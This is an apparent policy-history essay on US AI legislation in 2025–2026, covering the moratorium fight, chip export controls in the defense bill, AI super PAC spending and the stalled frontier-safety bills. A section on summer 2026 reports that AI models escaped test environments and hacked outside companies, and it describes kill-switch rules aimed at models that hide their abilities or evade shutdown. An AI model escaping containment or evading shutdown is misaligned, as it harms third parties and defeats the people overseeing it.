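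Republican officials in the states were probably more useful than any of these groups, because Republican senators had to listen to them. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other Republican governors wrote that they supported the president's bill but not a provision that took away their power to protect their citizens. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas whom Woolf interviewed in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, wrote an open letter asking the U.S. Senate to remove the ban. Her legislature had just passed a law to protect children from AI-related harms and wouldn't meet again in regular session for two years.

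By June 26, Republican senators Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky had reportedly signed a letter asking the majority leader, John Thune, to remove the moratorium. Two other Republican senators had expressed concerns. Opponents worried that even if they won a fourth vote, Thune would put the ban back in a final package of amendments, which usually gets a party-line vote.

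### From Sunday night to Tuesday morning

On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium from ten years to five and to exempt laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. She particularly wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which covers recording artists. She also thought the deal would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, Politico reported. Without her, the opponents had only two firm Republican votes.

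LawAI published a response by 9:55 that night. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, pointed out that the deal exempted a law only if the law didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The burden of the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so they thought a court would probably refuse to exempt it. Even if they were wrong, companies could sue to challenge the exemptions, and a state might have to defend each law separately.

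On Monday a coalition of more than 130 organizations made the same argument, as did ARI, according to *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a collection of statements released by Maria Cantwell, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) warned that companies could use the wording to attack age checks on pornography sites. Supporters of the deal disagreed, and R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* emphasized that general consumer protection and civil rights laws would still apply to AI.

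Populist supporters of Trump joined in that morning. In *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen describes an 8 a.m. call in which Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, told Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who hosts *War Room*, that the compromise was "actually worse than the original." They spent hours attacking it on air, and Davis says 3,000 listeners contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon also called Blackburn to say his audience would support her if she backed out.

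At about 8 p.m. Blackburn announced that the language was "not acceptable," and an hour later she filed an amendment with Cantwell to remove the whole provision. With Hawley and Paul, that made 50 votes, one short of a majority. Susan Collins of Maine then signed on.

Trump, who had reportedly approved the compromise, was the last hope of the moratorium's supporters. They expected a statement from him at 1 a.m., but none came. Davis says he had urged the president's aides to stay out of it. At about 4 a.m. on July 1, after a record 45 rounds of votes on the bill, the Senate removed the moratorium, 99 to 1. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote against removing it.

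The result was much closer than it looks from the count. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once he saw he had lost. On Monday morning, most people following the bill expected the moratorium to pass.

### How much the safety groups contributed

Several groups claimed credit. ARI writes that it "led the campaign" and that the moratorium would probably have passed without its work and that of other advocacy groups. Demand Progress (2025) says its campaigns led more than 100,000 people to contact Congress. NCOSE's *VICTORY! Dangerous A.I. Moratorium STRUCK DOWN!* stresses the objections that NCOSE and other online safety groups raised on the last day. All three groups have an incentive to impress their supporters, and ARI's page also lists its donors, including Open Philanthropy.

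The Republican staffers and conservative lobbyists who spoke to Nguyen gave all the credit to Bannon and Davis. So did Van Beek, even though he worked for a safety group and had reason to praise his own side. He said events "basically went down the way Mike Davis and Steve Bannon describe." But Blackburn's spokesperson denied that Bannon had talked her out of the deal.

The order of events supports both accounts. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that LawAI's analysis was public about ten hours before Davis called Bannon, and that advocacy groups took it to Senate leaders on Monday. Blackburn said the provision could let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives." LawAI said the deal would fail to save protections for kids and creators, and conservatives were a main concern of Davis's. The safety groups probably helped give Blackburn a reason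 to change her mind, and the populists made it politically safer for her.

LawAI's lawyers had been studying the text for days before the deal, so they could explain the new wording within hours, while senators were still deciding how to vote. Wasil had gone to Congress in 2023 without draft legislation, but by 2025 safety groups could offer detailed legal work when staffers needed it.

Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, gave the groups a lot of credit but doubted that this was a victory for AI safety in particular. Its author would have bet on the moratorium passing if it had covered only laws on extreme risks, such as SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Nobody can test that, but Blackburn did accept the moratorium when she believed it would spare protections for children and creators. Catastrophic risk played little part in the public argument, apart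 from remarks such as Greene's about "skynet."

Stopping a provision is also easier than passing one. The opponents needed four Republicans to join them on a single vote, for whatever reasons. A law on frontier AI would normally need 60 senators to accept the same text, and many of the groups that fought the moratorium had no particular interest in such a law.

The fight may still have helped New York's RAISE Act. Supporters had feared that the state's two senators, both Democrats, would press the governor to veto the bill. A political consultant told Obsolete that the industry had made it harder for the senators to do that by tying its cause to Cruz and to Trump's budget.

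### The defense bill and the December order

The moratorium's supporters immediately said they would try again. On November 18, Trump called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and suggested adding it to the annual defense bill. David Sacks, his AI adviser, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led the effort, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). They were particularly concerned about new rules in New York and California.

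The coalition responded faster this time. The day after Trump's post, more than 250 organizations sent Congress a letter opposing the plan, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). In May, Demand Progress had taken eight days after the committee released its text to send a letter signed by about 140 organizations. On December 2, Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, but he was still looking for another place to put it.

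Trump's silence had seemed to doom the moratorium in July, but preemption failed again even after he publicly endorsed it in November. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argued that both attempts failed because they offered no serious federal rules in exchange for the state ones, so child safety groups, Bannon's populists, left-wing Democrats and AI safety advocates could all oppose them. The industry seemed to be learning this too. Near the end of the fight, the head of a group funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman endorsed a broader federal framework than the industry would have accepted six months earlier.

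Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, he signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). A president can't repeal state laws, so the order relied on lawsuits and funding conditions. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department 90 days to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. As far as federal law allowed, states with laws on the list would lose access to some of the broadband money left over after states had paid for their broadband projects. The leftover money would total about $21 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise*.

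The order also directed Sacks and the White House science adviser to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws. Their proposal had to exempt state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI, but it did not have to exempt laws on catastrophic risks. The child safety exemption addressed one of the coalition's most effective objections. If Congress adopted it, child safety groups would have less reason to defend measures such as the RAISE Act, and AI safety groups would lose some of their strongest allies. Preemption remained a bargaining term in the AI bills of 2026.

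### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides also started spending on elections. On August 26, 2025, eight weeks after the Senate vote, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others pledged $200 million to two new super PACs, Woolf reported. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The industry's best-known super PAC, Leading the Future, had raised more than $100 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

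Public First, a rival network that supports candidates who want AI safeguards, also depended on an AI company. Anthropic gave it $20 million, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026), and Amodei personally gave $1 million. The network was much smaller than Leading the Future. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that by midyear Public First's main super PAC had about $494,000 left, while Leading the Future had $31 million.

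Both networks did well in the primaries. Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won and one had lost, with two races still to come, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Public First's advocacy arm had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only one.

The safety side's only loss was in the most expensive race. Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for a House seat in Manhattan. Fortune (2026) reported that groups on the safety side spent $19 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Micah Lasher won the Democratic primary with 39 percent of the vote. He told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

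Crypto and AI super PACs spent $250 million on the November midterms, much of it in competitive races. By the morning after the election, their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a declared winner, according to White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. The AI super PACs also lost their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

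That probably overstates what voters decided about AI. Most of the Republicans the AI committees backed lost, but Democrats won control of Congress that year, so many of those Republicans might have lost anyway. Anger about AI did play some part. Chow (2026) found in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers had helped shape several important races, although that is a different complaint from fear of losing control of AI. The change of party will matter more directly in the Senate Commerce Committee, where Cruz is due to lose the chair in January 2027.

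## Chip export controls and the annual defense bill

In late 2025, while the coalition fought to keep preemption out of the defense bill, some AI safety advocates were trying to keep the GAIN AI Act in it. The act would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced AI chips. The Senate passed it as part of the defense bill in October, but negotiators dropped it in December. A year later, the final text of the next defense bill contained three measures on chip exports, including a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China.

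Export controls require a company to get a government license before it sells certain goods abroad. Training frontier AI takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. Controlling chip sales therefore limits who can build the most capable models, and the Commerce Department already has a system for licensing chip exports.

### The timetable

Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year for more than six decades. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the process normally starts with the president's budget request in February, and then the Armed Services committees in both chambers write and amend their own bills. The Service also gives dates for the two most recent cycles in *FY2026 NDAA* (2026) and *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the latter only up to late July.

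| Step | 2025 cycle | 2026 cycle |
|---|---|---|
| President's budget request | May 2 | April 3 |
| Senate committee vote | July 9, 26–1 | June 10, 18–9 |
| House committee vote | July 15, 55–2 | June 4, 44–12 |
| House floor | Passed September 10, 231–196 | Passed July 22, 216–212 |
| Senate floor | Passed October 9, 77–20 | Motion to end debate on taking up the bill failed July 14, 50–46 |
| Negotiated text released | December 8 | December 8 |
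| Final votes | House December 10, 312–112; Senate December 17, 77–20 | Still to come on December 9 |
| President's signature | December 18 | |

An advocate's first deadline comes before any of these dates, because members' offices collect requests for the bill in late winter. In 2026, forms were due on February 13 at the offices of Rep. Luttrell (*FY27 NDAA Submissions*) and Rep. Vindman (*NDAA Requests*), on March 1 at Sen. Duckworth's (*NDAA Request*), and on March 20 at Sen. Graham's (*Authorizations Requests*). All four deadlines passed before the president's budget arrived. Luttrell's office refused incomplete forms, so a group should have its wording and reasons ready in January.

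An advocate needs a committee member to offer the text at a committee markup. If another committee also has jurisdiction over the subject, the House Armed Services Committee typically wants a letter from that committee's chair waiving its right to review the measure. An amendment that adds spending often has to include a cut to offset it. The Senate Armed Services Committee does most of this work in closed session, so outsiders may not learn what it decided until afterward.

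A group that misses the markup can still try for a floor amendment. In the House, the Rules Committee decides which amendments members may offer, and in July 2026 it allowed 320. In the Senate, amendments usually depend on unanimous consent, so it helps to get the text into the package the Armed Services chair puts together. By this point an advocate needs exact amendment text and a quick answer for anyone who might object.

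Committee leaders then settle the differences between the two bills in private, and they did so without a formal conference committee for four of the five bills covering fiscal years 2022 through 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), published in October, is addressed only to the four leaders of the Armed Services committees, the chair and senior minority member of each. Advocates can no longer get an amendment onto the floor, but those four can still add or remove almost anything. Advocates need allies among them, the consent of any other chair whose committee covers the measure's subject, and milder wording to fall back on.

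Once the leaders release the negotiated text, it is too late to change it. MeriTalk reported that the 2025 text ran to more than 3,000 pages. The House Rules Committee scheduled a meeting on it for 4 p.m. on December 9 (*S. 1071*, 2025), and the House passed it the next day.

### GAIN in 2025

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote the GAIN AI Act. It would have made Nvidia and AMD offer their advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

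GAIN entered the Senate's bill in a package of amendments from the Armed Services chair, Roger Wicker, according to *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), a late-September note from the law firm Akin. David Sacks, the White House adviser, was already urging Republican senators to remove it. ARI and American Compass, a conservative economic policy group, wrote to the Senate asking it to keep the provision.

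On October 9 the Senate approved Wicker's rewritten version of the bill by unanimous consent and then passed it, 77 to 20. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported that GAIN was in the text. The vote was on the whole defense bill, so it is weak evidence of how many senators wanted GAIN. Senators who opposed GAIN also had no need to hold up the bill, since they could expect another chance to remove the provision in the negotiations.

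The House had passed its own bill a month earlier without GAIN, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). House negotiators therefore had no version of the measure to defend, and it depended on its Senate supporters to get through about eight weeks of private bargaining.

Technology companies were split over GAIN. Microsoft and Amazon supported it because they buy enormous numbers of chips and it would have put them ahead of Chinese customers in line. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a republished Bloomberg story, describes a contest between "China hawks and AI safety advocates" and the chip industry, with the White House on the industry's side.

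Nvidia said the rule would solve a problem that didn't exist, because the company wouldn't deprive American customers of chips. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) answered that there had been backlogs for years. In late 2024, Nvidia's newest line, Blackwell, was sold out about a year ahead. ARI's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, telling investors that "everything's sold out." But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control* noted that China could buy only weaker versions of Nvidia's older chips. Chinese buyers therefore weren't competing directly for Blackwell chips. At most, making chips for them used factory capacity that could have gone to American orders.

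On December 3 Huang came to Washington, met Trump and visited members of Congress. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported GAIN's removal by early that afternoon, so his meetings that day probably didn't decide it. Months of White House opposition are a better explanation. Negotiators didn't oppose every measure aimed at China, since Nextgov expected one on investment in Chinese technology to stay in the bill.

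### Three chip bills in 2026

In January 2026 the Trump administration published a rule on exports of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip one generation behind Blackwell. Banks says the rule included GAIN's core principles. If so, GAIN's supporters got part of what they wanted, but the rule also let Nvidia sell China a better chip than before.

Banks's next bill, the AI Overwatch Act, went further than GAIN. It would prohibit sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to license each export instead of giving blanket approval. Before approving a license, it would have to certify to Congress that the sale wouldn't reduce American supply, tie up factory capacity, or help unauthorized users reach the chips remotely.

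Two related measures accompanied the bill. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require a way to check the location of exported chips, to catch smuggling. The Match Act concerns chipmaking machines, such as those from the Dutch company ASML.

Because the White House had fought GAIN, Banks also changed how he presented his proposal, describing Overwatch as writing Trump's own policy into law. In his July 15 press release, reproduced in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), he said he wanted to "reinforce President Trump's policy." That description was only partly accurate. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, saw the three bills as Congress's attempt to tighten restrictions while the administration was loosening some.

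Banks made his announcement in July, before the Senate had voted on any text, so inclusion in "the Senate NDAA" probably meant an agreement among senators about what the bill would contain. The Senate committee had finished its bill a month earlier, and on July 14 the full Senate fell ten votes short of the 60 it needed to start debating it. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) later described the final bill as a product of its own version and the one the House had passed.

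The private negotiations gave opponents the same opportunity they had in 2025. In late September, Mills reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026) that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. In November, former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt called for a bill without those provisions in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026).

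This time the provisions stayed in the defense bill. The Senate Banking Committee oversees export controls, and its chair, Tim Scott of South Carolina, agreed to the three bills on December 3. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval they needed. Leaders included all three in the defense bill text they released on December 8. On December 9, Congress was on track to pass the defense bill within days, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026).

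The Business Times gives much of the credit to a scandal. In early December, Huang testified at a Senate hearing that Scott led. Lawmakers asked whether he had knowingly helped advanced chips reach China, and about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. US officials accuse the former executive of being a Chinese spy. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

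The hearing can't be the whole explanation, because Scott approved the bills before it began and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. The controversy that led to the hearing may still have influenced him, and it must have made lawmakers less receptive to Nvidia in the last week of bargaining. But the three bills were already written and had sponsors in both chambers when the controversy broke. An advocate who started drafting after the hearing would have had less than a week.

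### Why testing and liability rules have a harder time

The Federation of American Scientists' *Gil on the Hill February 2026* (2026) compares the defense bill to the treat that hides a dog's pill. It explains that members put up with unrelated additions because nobody wants to be accused of leaving the country defenseless.

Members are freer to vote no on early versions of the bill. The House passed its 2026 bill by only four votes, after rejecting the first proposed terms for debate, and the Senate couldn't take up its own. Members face the most pressure to vote yes on the final text, so supporters of a measure most need to get it into that version.

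A chip measure fits easily into a defense bill, because keeping military technology from a rival is already a defense matter. But defense bills also carry measures unrelated to defense. The House Rules Committee's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a water resources act and the Fix Our Forests Act, so an AI testing law's subject wouldn't rule it out.

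Getting the consent of other committees is probably a bigger obstacle. A chair who dislikes a measure can refuse to let it be attached to another committee's bill. For chips, Scott's signature was the decisive one in the Senate. A law on testing frontier models would normally need the consent of the Senate Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chaired in 2025 and 2026. His objections had helped keep the safety institute out of the 2024 bills. Liability rules, which decide when a developer must pay for harm its system causes, would normally go through the Judiciary committees.

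Chip controls also divide the industry. GAIN set Nvidia against two of its largest customers, so senators who voted for it still had big technology companies on their side. A rule that made every frontier developer liable for accidents would give most of those companies a shared reason to oppose it.

Advocates have more room to influence the military's own use of AI, which the Armed Services committees oversee themselves. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) found that the 2025 law showed some caution about AI's risks but also pushed the military to adopt AI quickly. Such provisions could set a standard that civilian agencies later copy, but they don't bind a company training a model for the public.

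### Arguing from the race with China

ARI defended GAIN as a win for "U.S. economic competitiveness and national security." This argument is risky because senators who support a measure in order to beat China can use the same reason to reject anything that slows American companies down. Supporters of the moratorium on state AI laws had used that argument in 2025.

The language around the chip bills came to include winning a race to superintelligence. In July Banks spoke of an "AI race with the Chinese Communist Party." In December, according to WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026), he called it a "Super Intelligence arms race," and his bill directed the Commerce Department to write an "American Super Intelligence Victory Strategy." Many safety advocates believe superintelligence could kill everyone no matter which country builds it, so for them a federal plan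 to build it first is a serious concession in exchange for chip controls.

The controls could also make an international agreement on AI safety harder to reach. China's embassy objected to the three bills in July, and its spokesperson told the United States to "stop blocking and hobbling Chinese companies." Beijing might refuse to cooperate anyway, but the bills give it another grievance.

Defenders of this approach can reply that Washington was worried about China long before AI safety groups arrived, and would have kept talking about a race without them. They can also argue that a larger American lead is good for safety, because a company three years ahead of its rival can delay a model much longer for testing than one six months ahead. If fewer countries had enough chips to train frontier models, any future agreement would also need fewer parties, and technology that tracks where chips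 are could help verify compliance.

The argument about the lead depends on American companies using the extra time for caution. The published summaries of Overwatch describe no such requirement, and American companies also compete with one another, so a company far ahead of China may still feel it has no time to spare. GAIN was especially hard to defend on these grounds because it would have directly given American developers more chips sooner. There is a stronger case that Overwatch would slow AI development overall, though Nvidia will probably sell many of the chips it can't send to China to American companies.

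## The AI incidents of summer 2026 and the stalled Senate bill

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that two of its models, one an unreleased prototype, had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. OpenAI said it had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. Hugging Face had reported the break-in on July 16, before it knew who was behind it, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

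The Center for AI Policy had spent two years preparing for an alarm like this one but had closed a year before it came. The remaining groups were much better prepared than anyone had been in 2023. Several bills on frontier AI already existed, some with sponsors from both parties, and the groups knew the staffers who had written them. None of the bills had become law by early December.

The announcement met most of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, it suggested that much worse harm could follow, and Congress and the public learned at the same moment that OpenAI was responsible. But the actual damage fell on a few technology companies, unlike an oil spill that covers a coastline. The timing was also poor, because the House was due to leave for its summer break six days later and the two chambers planned only 33 more days in session together that year.

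### The bills of that week

Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act on the day of OpenAI's announcement. It would set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents. Warner's staff almost certainly started writing it earlier, and it looks like part of a package that was nearly finished when the news broke. Lau and colleagues list four AI bills that he introduced in July, with Senate numbers between 5051 and 5061, on subjects as different as job training and the cost of switching between online services.

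Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and would generally cover models that took at least $100 million worth of computing power to develop, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Grounds would include at least ten deaths, $100 million in economic damage, or an attempt by a model to hide its abilities or evade a shutdown order. Fines could reach $20 million a day.

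Companies would also have to report incidents and preserve the records investigators would need. Moran had proposed mandatory reporting a month earlier in the AI Incident Reporting Act (Nextgov, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026), so at least part of the new bill came from work done before the announcement.

The AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, two groups that lobby for safeguards on powerful AI, had endorsed the Kill Switch Act by the time its sponsors introduced it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads ARI, called the bill "an important step." On July 31, a group of watchdog organizations asked Congress to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

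The Senate Commerce Committee did not take up any of this before the summer break. Duball wrote that its chair, Ted Cruz, had reportedly been considering July 29 for a markup of AI bills. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Cruz called off his planned pre-recess markup, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. On July 29, Sam Altman was on Capitol Hill for a meeting with Cruz.

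### Proposals older than the incident

The oldest of the main proposals was the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal had introduced in the fall of 2025. It would require developers to submit their most advanced models to the Energy Department for testing before deployment. The tests would assess the risk of serious incidents, including loss of human control.

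The longest was a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released on June 4, almost seven weeks before OpenAI's announcement. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its main terms. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defined this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in property damage. The plan would have to cover risks from models a company used internally, including the risk of a model getting around human oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

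In exchange, the draft would override, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people used the models. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards.

Safety groups disliked this bargain. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake," and ARI had started running ads in Massachusetts that week urging Trahan to oppose it. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft for being bipartisan and for taking loss of control seriously, but also opposed the preemption. Obernolte, Trahan and four co-sponsors introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act, with the three-year preemption still in it.

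| Proposal | First public | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Fall 2025 | Testing by the Energy Department before deployment |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | June 4, 2026, as a draft | Published safety plans, with oversight by the Commerce Department; three-year preemption |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (Moran) | Late June 2026 | Developers must report safety incidents |
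| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | July 21, 2026 | Testing framework; voluntary incident reporting |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | July 23, 2026 | Developers must be able to shut models down; Homeland Security can order it |
| Draft by Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune | Terms reported September 11, 2026; no text released | Duty to prevent catastrophic risks; government power to block some releases; preemption |

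The bills put three different departments in charge, partly because sponsors disagreed about which had the right expertise. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, while Commerce already had a small AI testing center. The choice of department also helps decide which committee gets a bill, so sponsors who merged their bills might have had to give control to another committee's chair.

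### A resignation and a Senate draft

The Senate's leaders became publicly involved only in September. The immediate prompt was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, who warned that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with similar fears.

Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that lawmakers were "jolted awake." Her sources said on September 10 that only one AI safety bill had a chance before 2027. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was writing it with Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, and they might introduce it within a week. AI companies and advocacy groups were already sending staffers comments on the unreleased text.

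Coxon's resignation more likely sped up existing work on the bill than prompted it, although *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) attributes the bill largely to the resignation. Aides told Roll Call that the draft built on a Thune and Klobuchar bill that had cleared committee in the previous Congress, and Cruz had been planning an AI markup since at least June. Still, one employee's warning seems to have moved Senate leaders more than an actual break-in had. Coxon's claim needed no technical explanation, and it came just before Congress returned to Washington, while OpenAI's announcement had come just before members left.

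Stan summarizes the draft's terms, which Reuters reported on September 11. AI developers would have a "duty of care," a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. The draft would also override state AI laws.

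A year earlier, a Republican committee chair and the Republican majority leader would have been unlikely to draft a bill with a power to block AI models. Cruz had fought Biden's reporting rules in 2024 and state AI laws in 2025. The reported draft went part of the way toward the permit system CAIP had wanted.

### One week in the middle of September

On September 15, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their testing bill. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they warned that Congress "cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer." Around the same time, Hawley sent Altman 16 questions about the Hugging Face incident and asked for answers by October 1, and Lieu again promoted the Kill Switch Act.

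The left wanted to go further. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. He also planned a closed briefing for colleagues of both parties with the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton and others. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a new federal agency and certification of new models.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to use the fastest procedure available, asking for unanimous consent on September 16 to pass a bill requiring a kill switch controlled by companies rather than the government. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that he didn't know whether anyone would object, and that a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms and probably during the lame-duck session. Even if no one objected, his bill would still have to pass the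 House, where Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that he would take no action on AI before the election.

On the same day, 20 organizations and five individuals sent Senate leaders a letter that ARI (2026) published. The signers included the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, Encode, the Future of Life Institute, Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and Alex Bores, who had lost his congressional primary that summer. They demanded that any federal AI law include binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies. They also wanted the law to require independent evaluators to examine advanced models and how companies develop them, and to leave states free to pass stricter rules.

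In the 2026 letter, which no AI company signed, the organizations wrote that the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity." The 2024 letter for the AI Safety Institute, which the largest AI companies also signed, had avoided the subject. Advocates had become much blunter and were now asking for rules that would bind those companies.

The letter didn't endorse any of the bills in Congress, which probably made it easier to collect signatures, because the groups disagreed about the existing proposals. But a senator who agreed with every word would still have had to pick a bill. The groups had been commenting on the Senate draft privately, so staffers knew their views in more detail. By the morning the groups sent the letter, though, Everett and Gold were already describing the window for action before the midterms as "essentially shut."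 Eight weeks had passed since OpenAI's announcement, and Congress had been away for much of that time.

### Why the talks stalled

On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar both said there would be no committee action before the election, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. Cruz said he was frustrated. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," he told Everett and Gold for *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

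One obstacle was whether federal rules should preempt state laws. Companies and many Republicans wanted a single national standard, but most safety groups and many Democrats would accept federal rules only as a minimum. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that she wasn't part of the negotiations, and Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) reported that she raised her concerns publicly on X on September 9. Even if the negotiators wrote a bill without her, she could make it much harder for other Democrats to support it.

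Meanwhile, Illinois enacted a frontier safety law on July 6, and by mid-September California had two new laws setting up independent assessment and auditing of AI. Each new state law gave companies another reason to want preemption and safety groups more to lose from it.

Caleb Knapp, who lobbies for the Alliance for Secure AI, had warned in Fortune that preemption could keep Congress from passing legislation it would otherwise pass, and urged lawmakers to leave it out (Knapp 2026, *Congress needs an AI framework now*). But preemption was also what safety groups had to offer. A company might accept testing requirements in return for relief from state laws, and a Republican who disliked regulation might vote for both together. A bill with only the testing requirements would have been better for the groups but harder to pass.

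The groups may have held out for too much. The preemption in the FRONTIER Act was far narrower than the ten-year ban the House passed in 2025. It would have lasted three years and covered only laws on development, and the bill imposed real obligations on companies. But those development laws mattered most for catastrophic risk, and Congress might have let the federal rules weaken or go unenforced. The groups also depended on allies who had joined them to protect state laws, and accepting preemption for the sake of frontier safety could have split the coalition that had defeated it twice. There is no sign that the groups' support would have gotten the bill a vote, since Johnson opposed acting at all.

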